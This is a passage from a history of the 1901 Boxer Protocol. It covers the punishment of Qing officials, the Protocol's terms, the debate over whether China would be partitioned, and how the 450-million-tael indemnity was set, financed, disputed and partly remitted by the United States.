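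The change to "severest punishment" settled little, because the diplomats now said that even the least guilty man deserved death. Li and Qing agreed to Yuxian's execution and Zhuang's suicide but said that executing Duan or his brother, Duke Lan, was impossible. Satow insisted on their deaths until everyone accepted a formula from Chinese law. The court would sentence both men to await beheading, and the emperor could then immediately spare them and exile them for life to Xinjiang, in the far west.

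| Official | What the powers demanded in February 1901 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Prince Duan | Death sentence, or life imprisonment in Xinjiang if the emperor spared him | Exile, but apparently not in a Xinjiang prison |
| Duke Lan | The same | Exile to Xinjiang |
| Prince Zhuang | Suicide | Suicide, 21 February |
| Yuxian | Execution | Execution, 22 February |
| Yingnian, a police chief in Beijing | Execution | Suicide, 24 February |
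| Zhao Shuqiao, minister of justice | Execution | Suicide, 24 February |
| Qixiu, minister of rites | Execution | Execution, 26 February |
| Xu Chengyu, a former justice official | Execution | Execution, 26 February |
| Dong Fuxiang | Loss of his command, with further punishment later | Dismissal and return to Gansu |

The powers also demanded posthumous punishment for three men, including Li Bingheng, and honours for the five officials whom the court had executed the previous summer. Conger supported the demand for honours with translations of three memorials by Yuan Chang and Xu Jingcheng. The third memorial names seven men for severe punishment, six of whom were on the diplomats' list. But some historians doubt that the court received all of these memorials, so they are better evidence of whom people blamed than of what the two men told Cixi.

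Meanwhile, Waldersee tried to frighten the court. On 15 February he ordered the allied armies to prepare for large operations by the end of the month, with eight days' supplies for difficult mountain roads. The rumoured target was Xi'an. Conger called the order a bluff and a march to Xi'an "practically impossible". He also told his colleagues that no power had the right to resume operations alone while all were negotiating.

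The bluff may have worked. A decree of 13 February had spared several of the men, but on 21 February the court gave way on nearly all of them. The court had another reason to hurry, because the diplomats were refusing to discuss the foreign garrisons until China had punished these officials.

According to a press cable in Papers Past's *War in China*, secretaries at the legations considered the result "a Chinese triumph", because the court was beheading only Yuxian and suicide carried no disgrace. But a few days later the Chinese authorities also beheaded Qixiu and Xu Chengyu in Beijing, where Japanese troops had been holding them.

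China succeeded more clearly in Dong's case. Li and Qing said that he was so popular in Gansu that harsh treatment would start a revolt. They had an obvious motive to exaggerate, but the danger was real, since Gansu had seen a major Muslim rebellion in 1895 and Dong still had soldiers. No foreign army could reach him. Before the powers presented their demands, Conger reported that his colleagues would relent over Dong if China could show that it could not carry out the sentence.

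In May 1901 an Irish member of Parliament asked whether the allies had stopped demanding the execution of Duan and Dong. The government replied that Duan was already imprisoned in Turkestan and that Dong was in Gansu "to await further punishment" (Hansard, 1901). Later accounts place Duan in Mongolia or Manchuria instead. Dong was living at home, and he died in 1908 without further punishment.

The diplomats then turned to the provinces, where they first wanted ten executions and 86 lesser punishments, according to *Mr. Rockhill to Mr. Hay*. President McKinley had instructed William Rockhill, the American commissioner who had taken over from Conger, to oppose more bloodshed, and the diplomats cut the executions to four. Russia's minister did not sign the list of punishments.

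The list was rough. It identified several magistrates only by their posts, and missionaries soon wrote to clear some of the accused. An American missionary thought the magistrate of Taigu, in Shanxi, was probably innocent of the deaths there, so Rockhill asked China to suspend his punishment. On 29 April the court ordered three beheadings, an investigation of a fourth man and lesser penalties for 48 others. China had again obtained lighter terms, but foreign ministers were now choosing which Chinese magistrates should lose their jobs.

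### Terms that soon expired

In much of the Protocol, the powers declared that China had met the conditions of the joint note and listed the decrees and payments that proved it.

China completed the apologies almost at once. Prince Chun, the emperor's younger brother, left for Germany in July 1901. Wilhelm II wanted Chun's attendants to kowtow, but Chun waited in Switzerland until the Germans dropped the demand. The apology to Japan went more smoothly. China also paid for monuments in the foreign cemeteries that Boxers had wrecked, at about 10,000 taels for each cemetery around Beijing and 5,000 for each in the provinces. Ketteler's arch stayed in place until Germany lost the First World War, when the Chinese took it down and rebuilt it in a park as a monument to the Allied victory.

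China suspended official examinations for five years in every town where people had killed or mistreated foreigners. The examinations were the main route into government, so this penalty fell on educated families, many of whom had taken no part in the violence. It was meant to make local gentry restrain their neighbours. The court partly avoided it by holding the national examinations of 1903 and 1904 in Kaifeng instead of Beijing. In 1905, before the five years were up, it abolished the examination system.

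The arms ban covered weapons, ammunition and materials used only to make them. It began in August 1901 and ran for two years. The powers could extend it if they thought it necessary, but they let it lapse. China could still make its own weapons during the ban, as Aoki had predicted, so the ban did not stop Yuan Shikai from building up his army.

For two years, officials in every district also had to post decrees that announced the punishments and permanently banned membership of anti-foreign societies on pain of death.

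### Terms that lasted

A related decree made every governor and local official responsible for protecting foreigners. Any official who failed to suppress trouble immediately and punish the guilty would lose his post and could never hold another. Conger proposed this rule, which gave diplomats a permanent means of influencing Chinese appointments.

The court did not always apply it strictly. The diplomats' 1901 list had called on it to dismiss Yu Liansan, the governor of Hunan, over the murder of the Italian bishop at Hengzhou. Yet Yu was still governor in September 1902, after attackers killed two British missionaries at Chenzhou. In a decree that Conger (1902) forwarded, the court told him to arrest the killers and report which of his subordinates it should dismiss. The threat of dismissal probably made magistrates more careful, but it fell most heavily on junior officials.

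The most visible change was to the legation quarter, where Chinese residents had lived among the legations before the war and Chinese law had applied in the streets. The *Boxer Protocol (Peking)* put the whole quarter under the powers' "exclusive control", barred Chinese people from living there and allowed the legations to fortify it. Li and Qing objected to how much land the powers wanted, according to the Office of the Historian's *Index* to the American papers, but they could do little about it.

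The foreigners walled the quarter and cleared open ground outside so that guards could see anyone approaching. Chinese servants could live there, but other Chinese needed a pass to enter. Each power could keep a permanent guard, and in 1918 the Americans had 222 men there, the Japanese 180 and the British 102. These forces were small, but in 1899 no foreign power had a permanent garrison in the capital.

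China also agreed to demolish the Dagu forts and any others that could block the route from Beijing to the sea. The United States had wanted only to disarm them. The allies did not want another column cut off as Seymour's had been, so the protocol let them occupy twelve places along the railway: Huangcun, Langfang, Yangcun, Tianjin, Junliangcheng, Tanggu, Lutai, Tangshan, Luanzhou, Changli, Qinhuangdao and Shanhaiguan. The occupied places extended northeast to Shanhaiguan because ice closed Dagu for about three months each winter, and the usable winter landing places were at Qinhuangdao and Shanhaiguan.

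After the Protocol, most of the occupying troops left Beijing and the rest of Zhili within weeks. The powers had been slow to trust the Chinese to police Beijing themselves. During the talks, the diplomats had refused to let Li and Qing bring some 3,000 soldiers into the city as police.

The garrison rights had the most serious consequences of any term outside the indemnity. In 1901 Japan set up a force in Tianjin, which Chiculture's *The Boxer Protocol and its Aftermath* identifies as its China Garrison Army. In July 1937 soldiers from this army clashed with Chinese troops at the Marco Polo Bridge outside Beijing, and full-scale war followed. By then Japan had also stationed men at Fengtai, which was near the bridge but was not one of the twelve places where the Protocol allowed garrisons. The Protocol gave Japan a legal basis for keeping an army so close to Beijing, though it did not make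 the war inevitable. Britain and the United States gave up their rights under the Protocol in 1943.

In July 1901 the court replaced the Zongli Yamen with a new foreign ministry, the Waiwubu, which ranked above the six older ministries. The Zongli Yamen had been a committee whose members usually held other posts, and foreigners often complained that nobody there could make a decision. The powers wanted the new ministry for their own convenience, but it was also useful to China because it gave Chinese diplomats a regular department with its own staff. The Protocol also set up a board to deepen the river approach to Shanghai, with China and foreign shipping interests each paying half, and provided for talks on new commercial treaties.

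### Why the powers kept the dynasty

The allies held Beijing, but they had no obvious replacement for Cixi. Some foreigners and Chinese reformers wanted to restore the Guangxu Emperor to power, but he was with her in Xi'an. Li, Liu and Zhang all supported the court, and the powers needed the cooperation of governors like them. The Chinese negotiators, like the southern governors before them, blamed Duan's faction for the war, so both sides could punish those men and spare Cixi.

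Direct rule would have been expensive. The allies had not managed to control all of Zhili, and China proper had seventeen other provinces. The powers wanted China to buy their goods, repay its loans and now pay an indemnity. A Chinese government could collect the taxes for the loans and indemnity much more cheaply than foreign armies could.

The powers also distrusted one another. In August 1900 Japan landed marines at Amoy, the port opposite Taiwan, after a fire at a Japanese temple, but withdrew them under pressure from other powers. In October Britain and Germany agreed not to use the crisis to take territory, and to consult each other if another power tried to. Germany soon weakened the agreement by saying that it did not cover Manchuria. According to a cable in Papers Past's *China and the Powers*, the allies accepted an American proposal in February 1901 that none of them should seek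 separate territorial concessions without international consent. Russia was negotiating over Manchuria at the time.

American histories have often credited John Hay, the secretary of state, with preventing China's partition. In 1899 Hay asked the powers to charge merchants of every nation the same duties, harbour fees and railway rates within their spheres of influence. In these first "Open Door" notes, he accepted that the spheres existed and did not defend China's territory. He went further in his circular of 3 July 1900, when the legations were under siege. He said that the United States sought a solution that would "preserve Chinese territorial and administrative entity" and keep trade equal throughout the empire ("The World and Japan" Database, 1900).

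Consular despatches suggest that the idea came from John Goodnow in Shanghai, who had been dealing with the southern governors. This would explain why the circular fits their bargain so well. The day before, Hay (1900), in *Mr. Hay to Mr. Porter*, had told France of the American promise to leave the central and southern provinces alone.

The circular did not bind anyone. Hay told his diplomats to pass on its contents but did not ask other governments to agree. Porter (1900), in *Mr. Porter to Mr. Hay*, reported from Paris only that the French foreign minister was grateful for the information. The United States had a small force in China and no intention of fighting Russia or Japan there. Later that year Hay asked about acquiring a naval base at Sansha Bay in Fujian, and Japan reminded him of his own policy. The circular gave the powers a respectable principle to cite against their rivals,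 but it restrained a power only where its rivals were already prepared to resist.

### Did the Boxers prevent partition?

Many Chinese historians have argued that the Boxers, though they lost the war, saved China from partition by convincing the powers that ruling it directly would provoke endless revolts. Hu Sheng, a leading Marxist historian, credited the Boxers with showing the powers that they could not conquer the Chinese people. Mou Anshi wrote a book in 1997 on the Boxers' resistance to partition.

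Robert Hart, who had lived through the siege, treated the Boxers as patriots with bad methods in his essays of 1900 and 1901, collected as *These from the Land of Sinim*. He set out three options: partition, a new dynasty or the repair of the existing one. He thought partition would bring unrest for generations and recommended keeping the Qing, whose orders the whole country still recognised. He also predicted that in fifty years China would have millions of Boxers with modern weapons.

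Hart knew China better than almost any other foreigner in its service, but he had a personal interest in keeping the country whole, because he would probably have lost the Customs if the powers had divided it. He also named partition, along with a miraculous spread of Christianity, as one of the few things that might prevent the future danger he predicted, so fear of the Boxers could have been an argument for dividing China.

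Chinese historians also often quote a remark attributed to Waldersee that no foreign country had the brains or the soldiers to rule a quarter of mankind. But in a report of February 1901 he described China's military weakness and empty treasury as an unusually good opportunity for partition. He emphasised rivalry among the powers as the obstacle. Britain did not want France in Yunnan or Japan in Fujian, Japan saw the Germans in Shandong as a danger, nobody would leave the Yangzi to Britain, and the United States opposed the whole idea. His comments as a whole support the Boxers' defenders less than the famous remark does.

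Other Chinese historians, especially since the reassessments of the early 1980s, have therefore put more weight on this rivalry. Chiculture takes a middle position: it accepts that the uprising hampered partition "to some extent" but condemns the Boxers for almost everything else.

The timing favours the sceptics, because the rush for leases had ended by the summer of 1898, when the Boxers were still a local group on the border between Shandong and Zhili. In 1899 Italy failed to get Sanmen Bay, Britain and Russia agreed to stay out of each other's railway zones, and Hay sent his first notes. The powers had begun to limit their competition before the Boxers were a national problem. They could still have turned their spheres into colonies later, so this evidence makes partition less likely but does not rule it out.

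The Boxers had no real following on the Yangzi or in the far south, yet the powers did not annex those regions either. Fear of a similar movement there may have discouraged them, but rivalry among the powers is a simpler explanation. In Manchuria, where Russia faced the least immediate opposition, the uprising nearly led to a permanent Russian protectorate. Russia, Belgium, Italy and Austria-Hungary also used the occupation to gain new concessions in Tianjin, small districts that they administered themselves.

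The war probably made direct rule look harder, but much of the resistance came from the regular army. The Boxers seem to have strengthened an existing case against partition, but also to have given Russia its best chance to seize Chinese territory.

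## How the indemnity was set, secured and collected

The powers left the Qing dynasty in place, and it now had to collect taxes to pay them. The Protocol set the indemnity at 450 million haikwan taels, which would come to 982 million with 4 per cent interest by the end of 1940.

### The claims

The joint note had given no figure, so each government added up its own military costs and its citizens' losses. The totals were still changing in the spring of 1901. Marlborough Express' *The Claims for Indemnities* (1901) carried a semi-official report from Berlin that Russia wanted £17 million, France £13 million, Germany £12 million and Britain £5 million, not counting private claims. William Rockhill, the American commissioner, put France's share at £8 million and the total claims at £63 million.

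A week later a member of Parliament gave Germany's claim as £7 million. He also asked whether Russia had offered to lower its claim if China accepted Russian terms for Manchuria. According to Hansard (1901), the government knew of no such offer and said that only the United States had settled on a figure, 20 million dollars.

The diplomats also had to work out what China could afford. They appointed a committee to study its finances. Ernest Satow, the British minister, and Robert Hart each wrote a memorandum. In a widely quoted estimate, Hart put the government's yearly revenue at about 88 million taels and its spending at about 101 million. China had no surplus, so it could pay only by raising taxes, cutting spending or borrowing.

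Russia and France favoured a loan guaranteed by all the powers, which would have given them cash at once. Britain objected because it could borrow more cheaply than most of the others and would have been lending them its good credit. Chang and Kao point out that the sum was too large for any bank, so Hart advised the court to agree a payment plan with the powers themselves, under which China would give them bonds and pay these off over several decades.

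The United States wanted a smaller total of around £40 million and suggested sending the question to the court of arbitration at The Hague. Rockhill told Washington that arbitration would only cause delay, but he made the proposal anyway and the State Department approved. The other powers did not take it up, so no independent body checked their claims.

In May the diplomats gave the Chinese negotiators the figure of 450 million taels. The Daily Press, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that China had offered to pay this in thirty equal instalments, using 10 million taels a year from salt, 2 million from the native customs and 2 million from likin. China also wanted a higher tariff. The instalments, 15 million taels a year, would have repaid the principal without interest. The powers insisted on interest, and on 29 May the emperor agreed by edict to pay the 450 million.

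The powers took longer to agree among themselves. On 21 June a British minister said they had all accepted the sum, according to the Lyttelton Times' *The Crisis in China* (1901). But Rockhill reported that Japan, Belgium and Austria-Hungary accepted the total and the 4 per cent rate only at a later meeting. Japan's minister had written a memorandum, listed by the Office of the Historian, on what his country would lose at that rate. Japan usually paid more than 4 per cent to borrow abroad, so it would lose money by borrowing against Chinese bonds that paid only 4.

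### One tael for every Chinese?

According to a popular story, the powers chose 450 million taels so that every Chinese person would pay one tael as a punishment. The ratio is about right, since most estimates put the population between 400 and 450 million. MIT Visualizing Cultures calculates that the indemnity came to about an ounce of silver per person.

The powers seem to have reached the figure of 450 million taels by adding up their claims. Rockhill's total of £63 million in April was worth about 420 million taels at 3 shillings each, and several governments had not yet finished counting. The occupation was also costing them more every month, so they drew up a list of claims up to 1 July. One would expect this process to produce a total of about 450 million. The American attempt to reduce the sum is also hard to explain if the powers had agreed to charge one tael a head.

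The powers may have noticed that the indemnity came to about one tael per person, and a round number was convenient. However, China had no modern census in 1901, so nobody could have matched the indemnity to the population precisely. With interest, the cost was more than two taels per person.

### Who received the money

The powers did not settle the exact division until 1902. Portugal, Sweden and Norway also received small amounts, although they had not signed the Protocol. The table compares the shares with the troops each country sent on the August march to Beijing.

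| Country | Share of indemnity | Principal (million taels) | Share of troops on the August march |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 29% | 130.4 | 24% |
| Germany | 20% | 90.1 | Small party |
| France | 15.75% | 70.9 | 4% |
| Britain | 11.25% | 50.6 | 16% |
| Japan | 7.7% | 34.8 | 43% |
| United States | 7.3% | 32.9 | 13% |
| Italy | 5.9% | 26.6 | Small party |
| Belgium | 1.9% | 8.5 | None |
| Austria-Hungary | 0.9% | 4.0 | Small party |
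| Others | 0.3% | 1.2 | None |

A press cable in Papers Past reported that Washington wanted to divide the indemnity by troop numbers alone, and that this would put Britain first, Japan second and the United States third. The ranking is doubtful, because Japan sent the most men to relieve the legations and Germany had the largest force in Beijing by November. But on almost any count of the troops who fought in Zhili, Japan would have received far more than it did and France far less.

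Each country's part in the march is an imperfect measure of what it spent. Russia was also fighting in Manchuria, and Germany had to ship its men halfway round the world, while Japanese troops had a short voyage. These were real costs, but most of the German soldiers arrived too late to relieve the legations, so in reimbursing Germany, China was paying for troops who had burned its villages.

The shares had even less to do with the number of people killed. Dozens of Swedish missionaries and their children died in 1900, but Sweden and Norway together received about 0.01 per cent of the money. Germany lost very few civilians and received a fifth.

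The powers did not reduce the indemnity to account for what their soldiers had stolen. *The Boxer Indemnity* (2006) notes that Europeans could regard indemnities as progress because they replaced indiscriminate plunder, whereas in north China the allies plundered and also demanded an indemnity. The Japanese army alone reportedly took nearly three million taels of silver from the treasury in Beijing.

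The United States was due 24.4 million dollars of the indemnity, but in 1908 it reduced this to 13.7 million, having decided that the rest exceeded its losses and expenses. No other creditor published a comparable correction, so it is impossible to say how far the whole indemnity exceeded the real costs. The American claim was one of the more moderate ones, so the others were probably inaccurate too.

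### The three securities

In Article VI, printed in His Majesty's Stationery Office's *Final Protocol between the Foreign Powers and China* (1902), China pledged three kinds of revenue.

China pledged whatever the Imperial Maritime Customs had left after paying the older foreign loans. The Customs collected about 25.5 million taels in 1901, and the older debts took 23.6 million a year from customs and likin together. Even with likin covering part of those payments, the customs balance fell well short of the 18.8 million taels a year that China initially owed on the indemnity.

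It also pledged the native customs in the treaty ports. These were older Chinese offices that taxed goods carried by junk, and Hart's service now took over those within about 15 miles of each port. Its foreign commissioners, who had dealt mainly with foreign trade, now taxed Chinese boatmen carrying Chinese goods between Chinese towns. In December 1901 Hart said that early receipts were much lower than expected, according to the New Zealand Herald's *The Chinese Indemnity* (1901).

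Finally, China pledged the salt gabelle, apart from the portion already promised to other lenders. Salt was probably the most valuable of the new securities because everyone had to buy it and the state already controlled its sale. Chinese officials continued to run the salt administration, but the provinces, which had been spending much of this revenue on their armies and other needs, now had to find that money elsewhere.

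### A higher tariff for the creditors

China had long wanted higher import duties, and in 1901 the powers agreed to them so that the indemnity would be paid. Because prices had risen since 1858, importers were paying little more than 3 per cent on average instead of the nominal 5. The Protocol raised the rate to an effective 5 per cent, starting two months after it was signed.

The Customs would tax imports by value until officials worked out new fixed duties from average prices in 1897, 1898 and 1899. The powers also gave up many of their exemptions. Since 1858 foreigners had imported goods such as clothing, soap, cheese, cigars and wine without paying duty. Only rice, foreign cereals, flour, gold and silver remained free.

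Total customs receipts rose to about 30 million taels in 1902, but the extra import duty went to the foreign creditors. The new duties were again fixed sums, and by 1917 the Allied powers had to promise another revision to bring the rate back up to 5 per cent.

Russia had wanted to hold a tariff increase above 5 per cent in reserve, in case the pledged revenues proved too small. Britain sold more to China than Russia did, so its merchants would have borne more of the cost. Many of them believed that Hart and Li Hongzhang were promoting a higher tariff as an easy way to pay the indemnity. The merchants would accept one only if China reformed its internal taxes in return, and they feared losing their best bargaining tool. Japan suggested a tariff of 10 per cent in exchange for abolishing likin on imports.

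Rockhill says the dispute held up the settlement for weeks. Satow insisted that China spend all the proceeds of any increase above 5 per cent on reforms. Russia dropped its demand for the time being, on condition that the powers act together at once if the revenues fell short. China therefore risked reopening the whole settlement with all its creditors if it failed to pay.

### The bankers in Shanghai

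China gave the senior diplomat in Beijing a single bond for the whole debt, which the powers would later divide into smaller ones. Each power appointed a delegate to a commission of bankers in Shanghai. Chinese officials paid the pledged revenues to this commission every month, and the bankers divided the money and issued receipts. Interest was due only twice a year and principal once, so China handed over the money months before it was due.

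The court lost significant control over its finances because it could no longer decide freely how to use the pledged revenues. Before 1901 it could spend the customs surplus on an army or flood relief, and delay other payments if it ran short. Now foreign governments had first claim on most of its large revenues apart from the land tax. The bankers, however, had no power to set taxes, appoint salt officials or inspect provincial accounts.

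Some of the money eventually reached individuals. According to Hansard (1902), the British government was still deciding in June 1902 how to issue bonds to private claimants. It had agreed to pay death claims of £100 or less in cash from the first instalment, due on 1 July.

The commission soon lost this role. *Minister Rockhill to the Secretary of State* reported in 1905 that China had agreed to pay each power directly, which left the bankers with nothing to do. The agreement followed a dispute over silver. The Protocol defined the indemnity as a gold debt and converted it at the exchange rates of 1 April 1901, when a haikwan tael was worth 3 shillings or 74.2 American cents. The principal was therefore £67.5 million, and its cost in silver could rise.

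### How 450 million became 982 million

The Protocol's payment plan divided the debt into five series. China paid 4 per cent interest on all five from the beginning but started repaying the principal of each on a different date.

Series A was 75 million taels, which China would repay at 4% interest in equal annual payments over 39 years. The standard formula for such a payment, P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n), gives about 3,829,600 taels for a principal P of 75 million, an annual interest rate r of 0.04 and a term n of 39 years. The plan used 3,829,500. In the first year, 3 million taels of this was interest and 829,500 reduced the debt. The smaller debt slightly lowered the next year's interest, so slightly more of that payment went towards the principal.

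For the other series, China at first paid only the interest.

| Series | Principal (taels) | Interest only, per year | Repayment begins | Yearly payment from then on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75,000,000 | – | 1902 | 3,829,500 |
| B | 60,000,000 | 2,400,000 | 1911 | 3,469,800 |
| C | 150,000,000 | 6,000,000 | 1915 | 9,384,000 |
| D | 50,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 1916 | 3,200,500 |
| E | 115,000,000 | 4,600,000 | 1932 | 15,466,350 |

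Chang and Kao print a column headed "interest rate" that runs from 1.106 per cent for Series A to 9.449 per cent for Series E. The column actually shows the share of the principal that China repaid in the first year of repayment, on top of the 4 per cent interest. For Series A, that was 829,500 out of 75 million. The figure for Series E is much higher because China had only nine years to repay that series.

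Adding the five series gives the yearly totals.

| Years | Payment per year (taels) | Total for the period (taels) |
|---|---|---|
| 1902–1910 | 18,829,500 | 169,465,500 |
| 1911–1914 | 19,899,300 | 79,597,200 |
| 1915 | 23,283,300 | 23,283,300 |
| 1916–1931 | 24,483,800 | 391,740,800 |
| 1932–1940 | 35,350,150 | 318,151,350 |
| Total | | 982,238,150 |

Chang and Kao give the same grand total but put 1915 in the same row as the four years before it. This would make the sum of the rows 3,384,000 taels too low, because repayment of Series C began in 1915. The grand total leaves out interest for the second half of 1901, which was 9 million taels. China could spread this payment over three years, with interest on the delayed amount.

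The plan kept early payments low but made the debt much more expensive. On Series E alone, China would pay 138 million taels in interest before repaying any of the 115 million in principal. By the end of 1931, it would have paid 664 million taels on the whole indemnity and would still owe about 263 million of the original 450 million.

The indemnity payments rose as China paid off its older loans. By Chang and Kao's figures, the old debts and the indemnity together cost about 42.4 million taels a year up to 1910 and 42.9 million a year after 1931. Germany had reportedly proposed a plan with small payments for 14 years and larger ones for the next 26. Rising payments were easier for China to manage in 1902, but they gave it no relief as the loans from the war with Japan ended, and its customs revenue would remain committed for another generation.

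### How heavy was the burden?

Hart estimated the government's yearly revenue at 88 million taels. On that estimate, the first indemnity payments took about 21 per cent of revenue, or 48 per cent when combined with payments on older debts. The principal alone was worth about five years' revenue.

MIT Visualizing Cultures puts the indemnity at only one and a half years' tax revenue, which implies an annual income of around 300 million taels. This figure and Hart's estimate probably measure different things. Hart's was close to what the provinces reported to Beijing, but the provinces also collected a great deal that they did not report. The draft national budget for 1911 showed revenue of nearly 300 million taels, after the court had made the provinces disclose more and a decade of new taxes had increased the total. The early annual indemnity payments were equal to about 6 per cent of that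 amount.

The higher percentages better reflect the court's position in 1902, because the court could not easily spend money that the provinces were hiding from it. The burden on Chinese society as a whole was much lighter, since 18.8 million taels a year came to less than a twentieth of a tael per person. But taxpayers did not share it equally, and they also had to pay the officials who collected it.

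### The provincial quotas

The pledged revenues were mainly a guarantee for the creditors. To raise the money, the Board of Revenue gave each province a yearly quota, totalling 18.8 million taels, almost exactly the first annual payment. Jiangsu had to send 2.5 million, Sichuan 2.2 million and Guangdong 2 million. Shandong owed 900,000, and Zhili, where the main battles had taken place, owed 800,000.

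The quotas reflected what provinces could pay, and they fell heavily on regions that had stayed out of the war. Liu Kunyi and Zhang Zhidong had saved the five provinces they governed from invasion, but those provinces together owed 6.8 million taels, more than a third of the total.

Governors chose most of the taxes themselves. They put surcharges on the land tax, raised the price of salt and increased the likin on goods such as tea, sugar, tobacco and alcohol. Some taxed houses and shops, or charged more for registering property. Higher salt prices were particularly hard on the poor, who needed about as much salt as the rich.

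Many provinces also minted copper coins with a face value well above the cost of the metal and kept the profit. This raised money easily until the mints produced too many coins, which then lost value against silver. The fall hurt farmers and labourers, who earned copper but owed taxes fixed in silver.

The indemnity's effect on taxes is hard to separate from that of other spending, because the court was also starting to pay for new schools and a modern army. Local officials also had good reason to blame foreigners for a surcharge, whatever they spent the money on. Still, governors put the indemnity quotas first, because missing a quota, unlike failing to fund a school, risked a dispute with eleven foreign states.

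### Separate payments to the missions

The joint note provided compensation for missionary societies and for Chinese people who had suffered because they worked for foreigners. It did not cover most other converts, so missions negotiated with local officials for money to compensate them. The Protestant claims around Tongzhou in autumn 1900 were an early example.

Chang and Kao put these local indemnities at 22.3 million taels. The negotiators then moved part of this sum into the main indemnity, which left 16.9 million for local governments to pay. This was small compared with the 450 million of the main indemnity, but the payments were not spread over 39 years. Officials often raised the money quickly from the counties where the violence had occurred. Villagers who had taken no part in the violence could see their taxes going to Christian neighbours they had quarrelled with for years.

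Some missions were wary of taking money for the dead, and Protestants in Shanxi refused any indemnity for the Christians who had been killed. According to *The Boxer Indemnity*, the provincial authorities instead agreed to pay 50,000 taels a year for ten years for a Western-style university, which they would run jointly with the missionaries during that time. The province paid half a million taels in total, but its own students benefited.

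### Tax revolts

The new levies soon led to violence. In 1901 the magistrate of Guangzong county, in southern Zhili, tried to collect money for a local mission indemnity. Jing Tingbin, who held a military examination degree, organised villages to refuse payment. By the spring of 1902 the protest had become an armed rising. Its slogan was "Sweep away the Qing, destroy the foreigners", whereas the Boxers had promised to support the dynasty. Yuan Shikai, now governor-general of Zhili, sent troops who killed many villagers and executed Jing.

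Other groups copied the Boxers' rituals and rebelled in Sichuan the same year. Sichuan had the second-largest indemnity quota, but it also had a drought and a long history of attacks on converts, so the indemnity was probably only one cause of the rebellion.

Zhao Sanduo, the boxing teacher from the Liyuantun dispute, was in his sixties when he came out of hiding to join Jing's revolt. Soldiers captured him, and he died in prison that summer.

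## How the indemnity was disputed, suspended and returned

China and its creditors were arguing about the indemnity within months of the first instalment, because silver had fallen well below the Protocol rate of 3 shillings a tael.

### Taels or gold?

For example, a debt to Britain of 100,000 taels equalled £15,000 at the Protocol rate, but in 1902 that much silver was worth only £13,000. To pay the full £15,000, China would have needed about 115,400 taels, or 15 per cent more silver. On the whole of the first year's payment, the difference was about 2.9 million taels, more than any province's yearly quota.

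The Protocol, printed in *Directory and Chronicle 1904* (1904), called the indemnity "a gold debt", but China paid only the number of taels in the schedule. Wellington Koo, China's acting foreign minister in 1923, later summarised China's argument in a note that Bell, in *The Minister in China (Schurman) to the Secretary of State*, forwarded to Washington. China had accepted that the debt was in gold but argued that the Protocol had converted it into silver at a stated rate. The bond and the payment plan both gave the sums in taels. For nearly three years China refused to make up the shortfall in gold value or to sign separate bonds in each creditor's currency.

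Historians still disagree about this argument. Wang Shu-huai, who published a history of the indemnity in 1974, thought the Protocol was unclear about whether China should pay in gold or silver. Chang and Kao think the payment plan gave China legal grounds to refuse. But Article VI of the Protocol required China to pay in gold or at the exchange rates on the dates payments fell due. That provision would have been pointless if the 1901 rate applied for 39 years, so China probably had the weaker case.

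In January 1903 China offered to pay in gold if it could collect import duties in gold, according to a cable in Taranaki Daily News' *Affairs in China* (1903). Its income would then have risen with its debts whenever silver fell. The United States rejected the offer and said it would accept silver. The Times, quoted in Manawatu Herald's *The Powers and China* (1903), objected that commercial nations could not agree to raise the new tariff by a third to lighten China's burden. That January, France and Russia joined the other powers in warning that refusing to pay in gold would gravely violate the Protocol.

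The two sides settled on 2 July 1905. China paid 8 million taels for the shortfall up to the end of 1904, plus 4 per cent interest from 1 January 1905 until it paid. The 8 million taels was close to the creditors' real loss. At each year's average exchange rate, the instalments for 1902 to 1904 and the delayed interest from 1901 fell about 7.4 million taels short, and interest on that shortfall would have added roughly half a million.

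For future payments, each power could choose to receive silver at the London price, gold bills or telegraphic transfers, and had to keep that choice "till the debt is extinguished". Most chose telegraphic transfers in their own currencies. China could buy these from whichever bank offered the best price, and it earned 4 per cent interest on money it paid in before the due date.

Chang and Kao write that the United States led the demand for the 8 million taels and that Prince Qing gave in immediately, but neither claim fits the other evidence well. Washington had been willing to take silver in 1903, and China had held out for almost three years and bargained before it lost the main point. Rockhill, by then the American minister in Beijing, described the powers' note of July 1905 as accepting proposals for a settlement, and the wording of those proposals suggests that Chinese officials had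 drafted them.

Smaller arguments continued. That October, Rockhill reported a disagreement over £27,000, because the bankers and the Shanghai taotai had used different rates to convert the payments for the first half of the year. China offered to split the difference. Most of the ministers agreed, but the Russian chargé d'affaires objected because his government had already told China it would accept silver.

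### When silver rose

The 1905 arrangement left China with all the exchange-rate risk, but China would also gain if silver rose. The table uses Chang and Kao's yearly average rates to show how many taels China needed to pay £1 million.

| Year | Value of one haikwan tael | Taels needed to pay £1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol rate | 3s 0d | 6.67 million |
| 1902 | 2s 7.2d | 7.69 million |
| 1906 | 3s 3.5d | 6.08 million |
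| 1915 | 2s 7.1d | 7.71 million |
| 1917 | 4s 3.8d | 4.63 million |
| 1920 | 6s 9.5d | 2.94 million |
| 1925 | 3s 5.9d | 5.73 million |
| 1931 | 1s 6.4d | 13.02 million |

The price of silver rose sharply during the First World War. In 1917 a payment in sterling cost China about 30 per cent less silver than the Protocol schedule had assumed. Before then the arrangement had worked out fairly evenly. Koo counted 140 monthly payments between July 1905 and November 1917. The exchange rate with the French franc was better for China than the Protocol rate in 66 of those months and worse in 74.

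China benefited less from the silver boom than it might have, because its payments were suspended from December 1917 to November 1922, when silver was most valuable. It was still paying when the price of silver collapsed around 1930.

### The American remission of 1908

The United States was the first creditor to give up part of its claim. Congress passed a joint resolution on 25 May 1908, and President Theodore Roosevelt carried it out by executive order on 28 December. The order, published by the Office of the Historian, reduced China's bond from $24,440,778.81 to $13,655,492.69, plus 4 per cent interest, from the beginning of 1909.

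Accounts differ on how much the United States returned. Many histories say nearly 11 million dollars because the bond was reduced by $10,785,286.12. But Congress had also held back 2 million dollars of the reduced bond for Americans whose claims were still in dispute. The Office of the Historian shows that the Court of Claims awarded them $824,164.36 and that the remaining $1,175,835.64 went back to China. Adding this remainder to the reduction gives $11,961,121.76, the figure in a later resolution of Congress quoted by Coolidge (1925) in *Executive Order 4268*. Neither total includes the interest that China no longer owed on the cancelled principal.

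According to a letter published by the Office of the Historian, China was still depositing instalments on the original bond in 1913, about 1.08 million dollars for the year, and the American Treasury worked out how much to refund. Congress had let the president return the money "at such times and in such manner" as he thought just, so the American government could in principle stop the refunds if it disliked how China used them.

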